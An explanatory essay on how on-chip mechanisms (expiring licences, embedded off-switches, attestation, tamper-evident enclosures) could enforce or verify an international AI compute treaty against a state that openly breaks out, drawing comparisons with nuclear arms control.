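# On-Chip Enforcement Against a State That Breaks Out of an AI Treaty

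## What breakout from an AI treaty means and what chips could do about it

Several researchers have proposed international treaties that would limit how much computing power, or compute, anyone may use to build an AI system. Companies train the most capable systems by running a program over huge quantities of data for weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. Most of those chips are graphics processors (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines a typical rule, under which no training run may use more than an agreed total of compute. Scher and Thiergart mainly have in mind an agreement between the United States and China.

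*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains why compute suits a treaty better than data or algorithms do. Big training runs need buildings and a lot of electricity, which outsiders can notice. Governments can restrict who gets advanced chips because few companies can make them. Compute can also be counted, usually in FLOPs. A FLOP is a single floating-point operation, roughly one addition or multiplication.

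A treaty could limit the total FLOP used in a training run, or it could limit the number of chips or operations per second linked together in one cluster. The EU's AI Act uses total FLOP, attaching extra duties to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. US Executive Order 14110 of 2023 included a cluster threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second, combined with a minimum networking speed, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. These are domestic rules that trigger reports and safety duties but do not ban any training run. A treaty would have to set its own limits.

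The two kinds of cap are related because the number of chips determines how long a training run takes. The H100, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a yardstick, can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second in the number format usual for training (an "H100-equivalent" is that much computing power from any chip). Ten thousand H100s working at 40% of their top speed do 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, so they reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. Half as many chips would take twice as long. A state that wants to break the treaty therefore needs both enough chips and enough time to use them, and the other parties can try to deny it either one.

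No treaty of this kind was in force in early December 2026. In April, Ansari found that the international proposals were still concepts or in early negotiation, and diplomacy since then has not produced a limit on compute. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the two countries agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Its aims are modest, as US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described them in Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*: to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing models, keep human judgment in control and open a channel for reporting serious incidents. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said that the two had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* adds that no written statement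 from the talks contains this agreement, and that Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. The designs below are therefore plans for a treaty that nobody has officially drafted or signed.

### Breakout and its four routes

Breakout is a state's deliberate move to do what a treaty forbids before the other parties can stop it. The word comes from nuclear arms control, where analysts estimate how long a state would need to make enough material for one bomb.

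In a covert breakout, the state pretends to comply with the treaty. It has to satisfy inspectors and produce plausible records, which slows it down. Scher and Thiergart expect a covert violator to spread its training run over many modest collections of chips, perhaps 5,000 in each, because one giant data centre would draw attention. In an overt breakout, the state stops hiding. It can expel the inspectors and use all its chips at once, but everyone then knows that the race has started. A state may well begin covertly and go overt when someone catches it, or when its head start is large enough that it no longer minds being discovered.

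Most of the technical writing on AI treaties concerns covert violations. Scher and Thiergart leave enforcement out of their scope. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) addresses a state that is determined to conceal what it does. But a state that has sent the inspectors home no longer cares whether its records are consistent, and some of the cleverest verification methods then provide no further information.

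A state that breaks out can get its computing power by four routes:

- It can seize installed chips. Data centres on its territory hold chips that belong to local companies, to foreign cloud providers or to the state itself. Police or soldiers take over the buildings, and engineers start the forbidden work. Nobody has altered the chips, so any lock inside them still functions, and so does any permission that has not yet run out.
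- It can rewrite the firmware, the low-level software that starts a chip and controls its basic functions. If the lock is a piece of firmware, new firmware can leave it out, and engineers can copy one working file to every chip of the same model.
- It can attack the hardware. Specialists open the package, probe the circuits or disturb the power supply, in order to read out a secret or to disable the part that does the checking. Designers can answer with tamper-evident hardware, which shows afterwards that someone attacked it, or with tamper-responding hardware, which disables itself during the attack.
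- It can turn to chips that never had a lock: models sold before the treaty, smuggled chips, or chips from its own factories.

A state could combine these, most obviously by running the seized chips until their permissions expire while its engineers work on the firmware.

### Keys, signatures and firmware

How hard it is to replace firmware or forge a permission depends on digital signatures, a standard tool of cryptography. The signer generates two very large, mathematically linked numbers, keeps one secret (the private key) and hands out the other (the public key). Software combines the private key with a message to produce a signature, a number that fits only that message. Anyone with the public key can test the fit, and the test fails if even one character of the message has changed. Calculating the private key from the public key is possible in principle, but on present computers it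 would take far too long to be practical. A valid signature shows who signed the message and that nobody has altered it since, but it does not hide the message.

A usage licence is a signed message that lets a locked chip run for a limited time or a limited quantity of work. Without one, the chip stops or slows. To get a licence, the chip could generate a random number and send it to the issuer with its own serial number. The issuer would sign a message containing both numbers and a limit, say 30 days or a fixed count of operations. The chip would check the signature against a public key that the manufacturer built permanently into its circuits and, if the signature is valid, run up to the limit. The random number is meant to stop the owner from reusing an old licence. The chip also needs a clock that the owner cannot turn back if the licence has an expiry date, or a counter if it covers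 a quantity of work.

In this arrangement the private key never enters the chip, so a state that takes a locked chip apart finds only the public key, which cannot be used to forge licences. To get around the lock, the state has to steal the issuer's private key or alter the chip.

Secure boot uses signatures to control which firmware a chip will run. When the chip powers on, a small program that nobody can change after manufacture checks the manufacturer's signature on the firmware. If the signature is valid, the firmware starts and checks the next layer of software in the same way. If an owner writes new firmware without the licence check, the chip will not load it because it lacks a valid signature. To get past secure boot, a state must obtain the manufacturer's signing key, exploit a mistake in the checking program, or physically attack the chip.

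Attestation is a statement about a chip's identity, firmware or work that the chip signs and an outsider can check. Here the private key is stored in the chip. Nvidia already offers attestation through its monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence. As Nvidia describes it, a small program on the host computer (the "agent") collects measurements of the GPU's state, and the GPU signs them with credentials that trace back to Nvidia. An Nvidia server then compares the measurements with the values expected for genuine firmware and returns a pass or a fail. This check runs every day or on demand.

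If a chip passes attestation, its firmware is genuine and intact, but the chip could have spent the month on either weather forecasts or a forbidden training run. For a treaty, attestation would also have to cover the chip's workload, and Baker and colleagues still list checking workload code as an open research problem. A state that extracts a chip's private key could also use an ordinary computer to sign false reports as that chip. Scher and Thiergart call this the main security issue for chips that report their own location.

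### Three things a chip could do

Ansari sorts 20 proposed hardware mechanisms by whether they monitor, verify or enforce. When a state has openly broken out of the treaty, a cruder sorting is more useful, based on what happens to the chip once its owner stops cooperating.

| Function | What the outside party does | Who holds the power | What happens if the owner stops cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
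| Licence that expires by default | Signs a new permission at regular intervals | Whoever holds the licence-signing key: a manufacturer, a government, or several governments jointly | The chip runs until its current licence ends, then stops or slows |
| Remote disable command | Nothing, until it sends an order to stop | Whoever can sign the order and get it to the chip | If the owner cuts the connection first, the order never arrives and the chip runs on |
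| Verification-only reporting | Requests and checks signed reports | The owner, who decides what the chip does; outsiders gain only information | The reports end and the chip runs on |

The licence and the disable command are both forms of remote disablement, and people tend to call either one a "kill switch", but they work very differently in a breakout. Under a licence scheme, a chip stops working unless the issuer renews its licence, so an owner who cuts the connection also cuts off renewal. A disable command reaches the chip only if the owner leaves a working connection in place, and a state that plans to seize its data centres can disconnect them beforehand. The serious proposals for locks therefore rely on expiring licences, whether the check sits in one guarded processor or, as in a design by Petrie, in thousands of tiny security blocks across the chip.

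Verification-only chips do nothing to stop a seizure, but if they stop reporting, that is evidence of a possible violation. Baker and colleagues point out that states could presume that a party which refuses to cooperate is hiding a violation, and nuclear non-proliferation practice already works this way. A single chip that stops reporting is probably in a broken server, but if every large data centre in a country stops reporting on the same day, the other parties hardly need an investigation to infer a violation. Chips also don't have to be the only means of verification. Baker and colleagues count six separate layers, including network taps outside the chip, whistleblower programmes and espionage, and Scher and Thiergart think that physical inspections can often stand in for technology that is not ready.

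Unlike reporting, licensing lets whoever issues the licences cut off computing power to a country that has broken no rule, or threaten to. Baker and colleagues therefore advise caution with verification mechanisms that double as enforcement tools, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. That would protect an honest owner from a single hostile government. Its effect in a crisis would depend on the default. If several parties must sign to renew a licence, one objector can shut the chips down. If several must sign to withhold it, one ally of the violator can keep the chips running by refusing.

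### What exists in December 2026

Baker and colleagues say some versions of on-chip security features are already common because they protect customers from hackers. Examples include secure boot and confidential computing, which shields data from other users of the same machine. Attestation is newer, and Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence supports it on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not on the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, the service covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs.

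Fleet Intelligence also gives a rough location. TechInformed, citing Reuters, explains that the agent relies on the time a signal takes to travel to Nvidia's servers. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if an answer comes back 10 milliseconds after the server's query, the machine that answered is at most 1,500 kilometres away. An owner can make a chip look farther away than it is by delaying the answer, but cannot make it look nearer. The weak spot is again the private key, because a different machine close to the server could use a copy of it to answer in the chip's place.

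On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to install the tool. TechRadar notes that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for not complying. Nvidia describes the tool as read-only, meaning that it collects data but changes nothing on the machine. If an operator deletes it, the monitoring stops but the operator keeps the chips. The tool is the closest thing now in use to a verification-only design, but it reports to an American company, which no treaty partner would accept as it stands.

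The US Congress is considering whether to make such checks compulsory. The Chip Security Act (H.R. 3447), introduced in May 2025, is meant to stop middlemen from smuggling into China chips that American companies sell legally abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026. Press accounts disagree about what it would require. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, a Reuters report, says that chipmakers would have to track the location of advanced processors. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*, citing Bloomberg, says that the bill requires neither location tracking nor a remote shut-off.

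The committee's text, quoted at length in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), supports the milder reading. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported advanced chips, but it could choose among several kinds, including location signals and periodic on-site audits. A separate rule, due in the same year, would require companies to tell the department when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, or when there are signs of tampering. Stronger mechanisms might follow, but by Rehman's count they could arrive as late as four years after enactment.

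Companies and lawmakers have also argued over whether location signals would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that they could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account from MIT Technology Review. Foster has nothing in writing and Nvidia did not confirm his account, but it became easier to believe a few weeks later, when the company decided to impose its own location tool. Even if the tool works against smugglers, it may not survive an attack by a state, which is a much stronger opponent.

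The bill had not become law by 3 December 2026. Negotiators were working on language from it for the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that the leaders of both parties in the House favoured adding chip restrictions. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser of the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI put the chance as high as 65% that at least a couple of the pending chip measures pass. Even if the chip bill passes, it applies only to exports. It would tell Washington about American chips abroad but would not provide information about chips in American data centres, which any treaty with China would also have to cover.

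No chip in service has a lock strong enough to enforce a treaty. Nvidia stated in August 2025, while Chinese regulators were pressing it about its H20 chip, that its products "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). This is the company's own claim, but it is consistent with the engineering literature. Ansari describes on-chip metering, the counting that a quantity-limited licence needs, as technically plausible but without a working prototype. The H100 does contain counters that track its operations, but Nvidia built them for debugging and firmware can access them. Ansari therefore considers a lock built on these counters the weakest of the available designs against a hostile owner. Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop a proper version, and that such chips would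 take four more years to become widespread enough to matter, for a total of five and a half to eight years.

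## The case for chips that stop working without permission

If the treaty relies on observation alone, without locks on the chips, a state that breaks out can keep using every chip it has. With 100,000 H100s running at 40% of their top speed, it could do 10²⁵ FLOP of forbidden work in about three days. The other parties might find out within hours, but they would still have to resort to sanctions, sabotage or force to stop the work, or start forbidden training runs of their own.

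Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, call this stock of unrestricted chips a "compute overhang". The term covers the chips of every party to the treaty, including those that complied. When a verification-only agreement collapses, each party can immediately use its chips for the methods the treaty banned, and the resulting race could be very fast and very dangerous.

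If chips need licences that expire, a state that seizes its chips can use them only until the current licences run out. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) calls such a system a "Compute Pause Button". One of its authors works for PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development. The authority would normally approve renewals automatically but would stop in an emergency, so even chips bought years before would stop working once their licences expired. The scheme would also work in air-gapped data centres, which have no connection to outside networks, because someone can carry the licences in on a storage device.

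Al Ramiah and colleagues cite Intel's "On Demand" programme as a commercial precedent. It lets Intel activate extra features on its Xeon server processors after the sale. This shows that a manufacturer can control part of a chip it no longer owns, but the precedent is fairly weak because Intel is dealing with willing customers, not with a government that has just seized the building that houses the chips.

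Supporters also argue that a lock works even when the threat of punishment doesn't deter a state. A treaty that relies only on verification needs punishment to deter violations, and a large nuclear-armed state may decide that it can tolerate the punishment. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) lists "powerful states that can resist it" among the cases in which conventional deterrence fails and automatic enforcement could help. A lock could also support verification. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposes withholding licences from chip users who refuse to take part in legally required checks. A state that refused an inspection would then damage its reputation and also lose the use of its chips.

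### Petrie's embedded off-switch

The quickest way to make chips require a licence is through their firmware. Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) estimates that existing chips could support licences within a year if they already have three fairly common features: a check on the firmware's signature, protection against reinstalling older firmware, and secure memory that keeps its contents without power. But firmware licensing has a single point of failure, and Al Ramiah and colleagues rate its tamper resistance as low.

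Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, therefore proposes building thousands of small, independent locks into the chip's circuits. Each of these "security blocks" goes through the same cycle:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero, and the part of the chip that it controls does not work.
2. The block generates a random 128-bit number. The chip's owner passes this number on to the authoriser, which could be a national regulator or a group of treaty members.
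3. If the authoriser approves, it returns a licence signed for that particular number.
4. The block checks the signature and, if it is valid, adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
5. Each operation that passes through the block reduces the allowance by one. When it reaches zero, the block halts the logic it controls.

That logic has to be essential to the chip's work. Some blocks might perform additions, and others might route packets of data, sending a packet left if its address starts with 0 and right if it starts with 1. A computation comes out wrong if it runs through a few blocks that have stopped working, so an attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks on a chip without damaging the ordinary circuits beside them. Petrie argues that this reverses the usual situation in computer security, where an attacker has to succeed only once, because here the attacker has to succeed thousands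 of times on every chip.

The blocks would take up very little space. Most of each one is the circuit that checks signatures, which needs about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, that makes 36,000 transistors, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000 for the whole block. Ten thousand blocks would contain 400 million transistors. An H100 has 80 billion, so the blocks would add about 0.5% to its transistor count.

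An old licence would work again only if the same random number came up twice. Petrie estimates the chance that a new number matches any earlier one at about 10⁻²⁵, assuming a million chips with a thousand blocks each, licensed twice a day for five years. (His inputs multiply to a tenth of the total he uses, so the chance is even smaller.) He also suggests mixing several kinds of block on the same chip, including some that use no cryptography, so that one mathematical discovery would not defeat every block.

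The allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power, so if soldiers seize the servers, unplug them and drive them to a hidden site, the chips won't work when they arrive. But the allowance is measured in operations, not days, so a chip that sits idle with the power on keeps what remains of it.

The authoriser has to guard its private key. Anyone who copies the key can license every chip that depends on it, and anyone who destroys all copies permanently disables those chips. Petrie proposes backups in several places, separate keys for different batches of chips, and a quorum system that requires several independent parties to sign together. The quorum matters most for a treaty, because if an American company held the only key, the licensing system would constrain China but not the United States, whose government could order the company to keep signing.

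Petrie also concedes that a faulty block could stop an honest owner's chip, and that each round of licensing would require a chip to send out roughly 10 kilobytes of random numbers. That is a tiny amount of data, but random numbers look just like encrypted secrets, so the operators of an air-gapped military data centre may not want to let them out.

### Why the permission has to expire

A state can cut off communication with its chips before an order to stop arrives, and some chips may be unreachable from the start. Petrie describes chips in unknown places, behind shielding that blocks radio signals, with no internet connection. Petrie and colleagues say the only reliable remote off-switch is a licence that the authority can decline to renew.

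Under a licence scheme, the authority does not need to know where the chips are or whether they still exist, so licences could help with missing chips. Aarne and Petrie consider a government that claims to have lost chips that it has really moved to a secret data centre. If the other parties can confirm that nobody has issued licences for those chips, it matters less whether the claim is true.

Honest owners' chips also stop working if the supply of licences is interrupted. Petrie recommends making licences valid for long enough, perhaps days, to restore communication by satellite or by carrying storage devices back and forth. A longer licence protects honest owners better but also gives a state more time to use the chips it has seized.

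Designers could make expiry less drastic. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that either shut down or continue at reduced capacity when a licence runs out. Petrie and colleagues suggest a "baseline ruleset" that defines what an owner could always run. It might allow any computation on a small group of chips with a slow outside connection, or continued use of models that the authorities had already approved. I expect this would make governments more willing to accept locks and to use them, since withholding licences would no longer switch off a country's ordinary AI services. But Aarne and Petrie think the ruleset would be technically very challenging to include in early versions.

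### Rules that no state can rewrite alone

A licence decides whether a chip runs at all. Aarne and Petrie also consider ruleset agreements, in which the chips enforce rules about what they may run. The proposal belongs to a three-part study of "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", or flexHEGs, that Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned. A flexHEG device holds the AI chip and a second, smaller "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof enclosure. All data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can check the work against a set of rules. One rule might block any training run above a certain number of FLOP unless the model has passed agreed safety tests.

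In the simplest version, a handful of "approvers", probably major states or blocs, control the rules. The manufacturer puts their public keys into each guarantee processor during assembly, and the processor accepts a new ruleset only if all of them have signed it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the engineering part of the study, requires that the approvers, and nobody else, be able to update the processor. Each ruleset also expires after a set period, for example three months. If the owner has not installed a valid successor by then, the device locks down or falls back to the baseline.

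Aarne and Petrie see the difficulty of leaving as one of the main advantages of on-chip enforcement over verification. A state can leave an ordinary treaty by announcing that it has left. If its chips enforce the rules, they keep doing so after the announcement, and the state cannot write new rules without the other approvers' signatures. Unless it can break the lock, it has to make new chips without one. They therefore expect exit to be gradual, which would give other states a chance to react. They add that no single state has a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips even now, and that the parties could deliberately keep it that way.

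Slow exit would also make promises about the future more believable. Suppose a state is militarily strong but falling behind in AI. Its rival promises never to use AI to overpower it, but that promise will be easier to break in ten years than today. The state that is behind then has a reason to attack while it still has the military advantage. That reason becomes weaker if neither side can quickly undo the rules on its chips. I find this the most persuasive part of the case, because even the leading state benefits from accepting a lock if doing so gives its rival less reason to attack.

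The arrangement depends heavily on how many approvers must sign each decision. Aarne and Petrie would require all approvers to sign a change of rules but only some of them, such as a majority, to extend the rules already in force, so that a single objector couldn't shut down the chips. With three approvers, two could still refuse an extension until the third met their demands. If one signature were enough for an extension, a state could agree to stricter rules and then secretly extend the old ones for its own chips.

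In a breakout, letting the ruleset expire would shut down the honest parties' chips along with the violator's, because a ruleset generally applies to everyone. Extending it would keep the violator's chips running too, though still under the rules. Switching off only one country's chips would require licences for individual devices on top of the ruleset. Aarne and Petrie treat these licences as an optional supplement, and as politically more dangerous than the ruleset, because whoever issues them can single out a particular user.

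Petrie and colleagues also describe a milder arrangement, the "binding commitment". A state would apply rules to its own chips for a fixed period and could not remove them early, and the chips would prove this to other states. Each party would promise to renew well before the period ended, so a missed renewal would warn the others while the old rules were still in force.

All of this assumes that no state can bypass the lock. If one state secretly found a way around it, the others would still be restricted by their own locks. Largely for that reason, Aarne and Petrie themselves conclude that a verification-based agreement would probably be more stable.

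### Locks on nuclear weapons and the warheads in Ukraine

The closest existing thing to a locked chip is a nuclear weapon with a permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone from arming the weapon without the right code. The United States began installing these locks in the early 1960s, starting with weapons it kept in Europe with allied forces. Those weapons were on other countries' territory, where someone might try to take them, and a chip treaty would face a similar problem. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) cite the links as a precedent for requiring several parties to approve a large training run. They call their proposal speculative and think that perhaps only extreme circumstances would justify it.

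When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine inherited the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal, which another state had locked. It included 176 intercontinental missiles with 1,240 warheads (Budjeryn 2022) and 44 long-range bombers with their own nuclear weapons. According to the journal Russia in Global Affairs, Ukraine absorbed the strategic-forces units on its territory into its own army in April 1992. That December, its foreign ministry claimed a right to own all components of the warheads.

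Ukraine had the missiles, the units that manned them, and a legal argument, but it still could not use the weapons. In *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group in Washington, Budjeryn explains that the government in Kyiv never had operational control of them.

One estimate of how long Ukraine would have needed to gain control of the weapons comes from TIME, which reported during the dispute that the Russians expected the Ukrainians to take six months to a year to decipher the codes. That figure may be too low, because Moscow was trying to get the weapons back and had a reason to make the danger sound close. The estimate also seems to concern bombs and other shorter-range weapons more than the intercontinental missiles, and nobody ever found out whether it was right.

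Even if the estimate is right, the codes only partly explain why Ukraine gave up the weapons. If Ukrainian engineers had started work when the army took over the units in April 1992, they would have finished by April 1993. Yet War on the Rocks describes Ukraine's disarmament as still far from certain in mid-1993, and the country did not join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a non-nuclear state until 1994.

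Ukraine had other reasons to settle. The Los Angeles Times' *Ukraine Warheads Risk Catastrophe, Russian Says* reported that Russia had stopped its regular maintenance of the warheads in early 1992. Russia also refused to replace their tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that decays within years. Without it, the warheads lose much of their power. Ukraine also had no nuclear fuel cycle to sustain an independent weapons programme. The locks probably made a quick seizure useless and so left time for negotiation, but crediting them with the settlement would overstate their role.

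Chip locks are weaker than warhead locks in one respect. A warhead stays locked until someone wants to use it, but a chip in a working data centre is unlocked nearly all the time, so a state that seizes it can use up the remaining allowance. Chips should be easier to deny to a thief, however, because a state needs thousands of working chips to train a large model, and a locked chip has little value as scrap. A handful of working warheads would have made Ukraine a nuclear power, and even a locked warhead contains material for a new bomb.

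Control of the warheads in Ukraine was also one-sided, because Russia held the codes and Ukraine did not. Export controls work the same way, but two rival powers would not sign a treaty on those terms. A treaty between equals would have to lock both sides' chips so that neither side could authorize its own alone.

### The opponent Petrie designed for

In Ukraine, a government openly held the locked weapons. Petrie's design is mainly for a weaker opponent, a well-funded group outside any government that wants to unlock chips at scale without anyone noticing. An example is a secret project with $1 billion and good hardware engineers. He calls a state that has the chips and openly tries to unlock them the "ambitious" threat model. Such a state may have helped to design or manufacture the chips, may know of unpublished weaknesses in the cryptography, and may already own the equipment for sophisticated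 physical attacks.

He also aims only to prevent the unauthorised use of large numbers of chips, which he puts at 10,000 or more, so the lock could succeed even if an attacker unlocked a few hundred. That is a sensible aim for a treaty about large training runs.

The flexHEG proposal sets a higher standard, requiring its enclosures to withstand even highly motivated states, but Petrie and colleagues say that reaching it could take several years. CNAS notes that manufacturers do not typically design the security features on sale today to stop a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the chip. A state in open breakout has that access to every chip on its territory. Unlike the billion-dollar project, it can also recruit engineers and buy equipment without hiding why.

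## The case for detection and warning time

A state that holds every chip on its territory, employs good engineers and has no reason for secrecy may eventually get past any lock. Supporters of verification-only designs therefore argue that a lock doesn't have to hold forever, as long as the other parties learn of a breakout early enough to act. They focus on warning time, the time between the detection of a breakout and its success.

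A state also has less to gain from openly disabling a reporting system than from defeating a lock. Defeating a lock lets the state use its chips, but chips with a reporting system were free to run anyway, so disabling the system only alerts everybody. Reporting hardware therefore only has to withstand tampering by a state that still wants to look innocent.

Detection also threatens honest owners less, because nobody can use it to switch off their chips. Aarne and Petrie add that the owner of a reporting chip can always know what it is proving to outsiders and can refuse an illegal demand. States should therefore be more willing to sign a treaty that relies on detection.

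In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) call for warning signs that are both early and reliable. A sign is early if it comes before the violator gains a meaningful advantage, and reliable if a violation is very likely to produce it. They note that the US State Department committee behind the Acheson–Lilienthal report had the same idea in 1946. The committee wanted an international authority to own the dangerous nuclear plants, and reasoned that if a government seized the plants on its soil, the seizure would warn everyone else. Seizing a data centre full of reporting chips would give much the same warning.

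### How nuclear inspectors count time

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, puts numbers on this idea. Its "significant quantity" is the approximate amount of material from which someone might be able to make a bomb. Its timeliness goals set how soon inspectors should notice that such an amount has gone missing. The agency's *Safeguards Glossary* gives these figures:

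| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg of plutonium | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

The goals are longer for material that needs more work before it can go into a bomb. But the agency estimates that turning plutonium metal into bomb components takes roughly 7 to 10 days, so a violator that moved quickly could finish before the month is up.

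The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran aimed to lengthen the country's breakout time, which is how long it would need to produce enough material for one nuclear weapon. A White House fact sheet of April 2015 put that time at two to three months. The agreement was meant to raise it to at least a year, for at least ten years. Iran would cut its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from about 19,000 to 6,104, and its low-enriched uranium from about 10,000 kg to 300 kg. A year would give other governments time to confirm a violation and respond. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran began exceeding its limits the next year.

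### Where chips differ from uranium

Iran would have spent most of its one-year breakout time enriching uranium, but chips need no comparable step. A state could use them for forbidden training the day it seized them, so they are more like separated plutonium than low-enriched uranium. The remaining delay is the training run.

Negotiators could try to copy the Iran agreement by capping the number of chips a state owns, but the cap would have to be tiny. To make a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP take a year, they would have to limit the state to about 800 H100s, assuming the chips work at 40% of their top speed. Some data centres already hold more than a hundred times that many.

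Forbidden training also leaves no physical residue on a chip, whereas enrichment plants shed uranium particles that IAEA inspectors collect by wiping surfaces with cloths. Ansari adds that border detectors can pick up nuclear material but not chips, and that a trained model is a file, which people can copy and pass on. Inspectors therefore depend on records made while the chips were running, and examining a chip later will not fill a gap in those records.

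AI also has no stable equivalent of the significant quantity. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes little, but better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given AI capability. A FLOP limit therefore gives less warning each year unless the parties keep lowering it.

The comparison works better for the chips as objects, which a registry could track much as the IAEA tracks nuclear material.

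### An agreement that rests on proof

Aarne and Petrie describe a "verification-based agreement", in which a group of states, ideally including all those able to make AI chips, would build reporting features into at least a significant share of their data-centre chips. Each state would use these features to prove to the others that it was following the rules. Nothing on the chip would stop a forbidden training run. If a state broke the rules or stopped proving its compliance, the others would retaliate, probably in part by abandoning the rules too.

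Retaliating requires knowing whose chips are involved. Aarne and Petrie therefore want a registry of who owns each chip and, ideally, where it is. Inspectors would make random visits to confirm that the owner still had the chip and had not tampered with it. Owners would send failed chips to a trusted facility for destruction, so that a state couldn't falsely report working chips as broken.

Reports could also help show that a data centre did not host a large secret training run. If its records account for nearly all the work its chips could have done, too little capacity was left for such a run.

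This system does not exist yet. Harack, Trager and colleagues judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could not verify rules about data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. Their plan includes separate verification devices in data centres and a jointly checked facility that could run tests without exposing either side's secrets. They deliberately assume difficult conditions, for example that developers can spread a training run over many sites with little loss of efficiency.

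Five years would be slightly quicker than the five and a half to eight years that Ansari's sources imply for on-chip metering. Both figures are guesses from overlapping groups of experts. Aarne and Scher, who have each written their own proposals, also co-wrote the Harack report.

### Seals and self-destruction

Chips that only report can manage with weaker physical protection. Petrie and Aarne (2025) say in *Part II* of the flexHEG study that a tamper-evident enclosure is sufficient for verification if nobody could tamper with a large number of devices unnoticed. The enclosure doesn't have to prevent tampering, because a report describes work that the chip has already done. If inspectors find a broken seal, they can discount everything the chip has reported since their last visit and investigate.

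A promise about future use needs more than a seal that reveals tampering. Suppose a state guarantees that its chips will not train a large model during the next twelve months. A broken seal would reveal that the state had removed the restriction, but by then it could already use the chips freely. The enclosure must therefore permanently disable the chip when attacked, before anyone can reach the enforcing part or extract its keys.

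Tamper-responding hardware needs sensors that react within milliseconds, a battery to keep them working if someone cuts the power, and a way to destroy the chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest capacitors that would burn out critical circuits with a voltage surge. A tamper-evident enclosure probably needs neither a battery nor a self-destruct mechanism, so engineers could probably build it sooner.

An intermediate option uses a physically unclonable function, a circuit that derives a secret key from tiny physical irregularities, in this case those of the enclosure wall. Cutting the wall changes what the circuit measures, so the chip loses its key. The chip may still compute, but it can no longer sign a valid report, and the missing reports reveal the tampering even if no inspector visits.

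Petrie and Aarne would also borrow seals and round-the-clock cameras from nuclear monitoring. People have found ways to defeat some Cold War seals, but defeating seals across a large part of a data centre while cameras were running would be much harder.

Random sampling makes large-scale tampering even harder to hide. Suppose a state has secretly altered 5,000 chips in a fleet of one million, and inspectors examine 1,000 chips chosen at random. Their chance of picking at least one altered chip is 1 − (1 − 0.005)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. If they recognise tampering only half the time, they still have a 92% chance of catching it. A state that altered only one chip, which might be enough to steal a model, would almost certainly escape detection.

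### Ansari's standard for states

In April 2026, Ansari compared three kinds of attacker and argued that tamper-evident assurance is the right standard against states. Commercial firms mostly look for flaws in firmware and licence checks. Well-funded groups outside government can also attack selected chips physically, for example by measuring power use to work out a secret key. States can open the chip, probe its wiring and alter its circuits with a focused ion beam, a tool that cuts and deposits material at microscopic scale.

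Against the first two, hardware only has to make cheating more expensive than compliance. Ansari expects that a state's laboratory could break an individual chip, but considers it economically implausible that even a state would edit or probe thousands one at a time. The hardware therefore has to make an attack leave evidence, which inspectors could find on site, by cutting open sample chips or comparing a state's stock with the registry.

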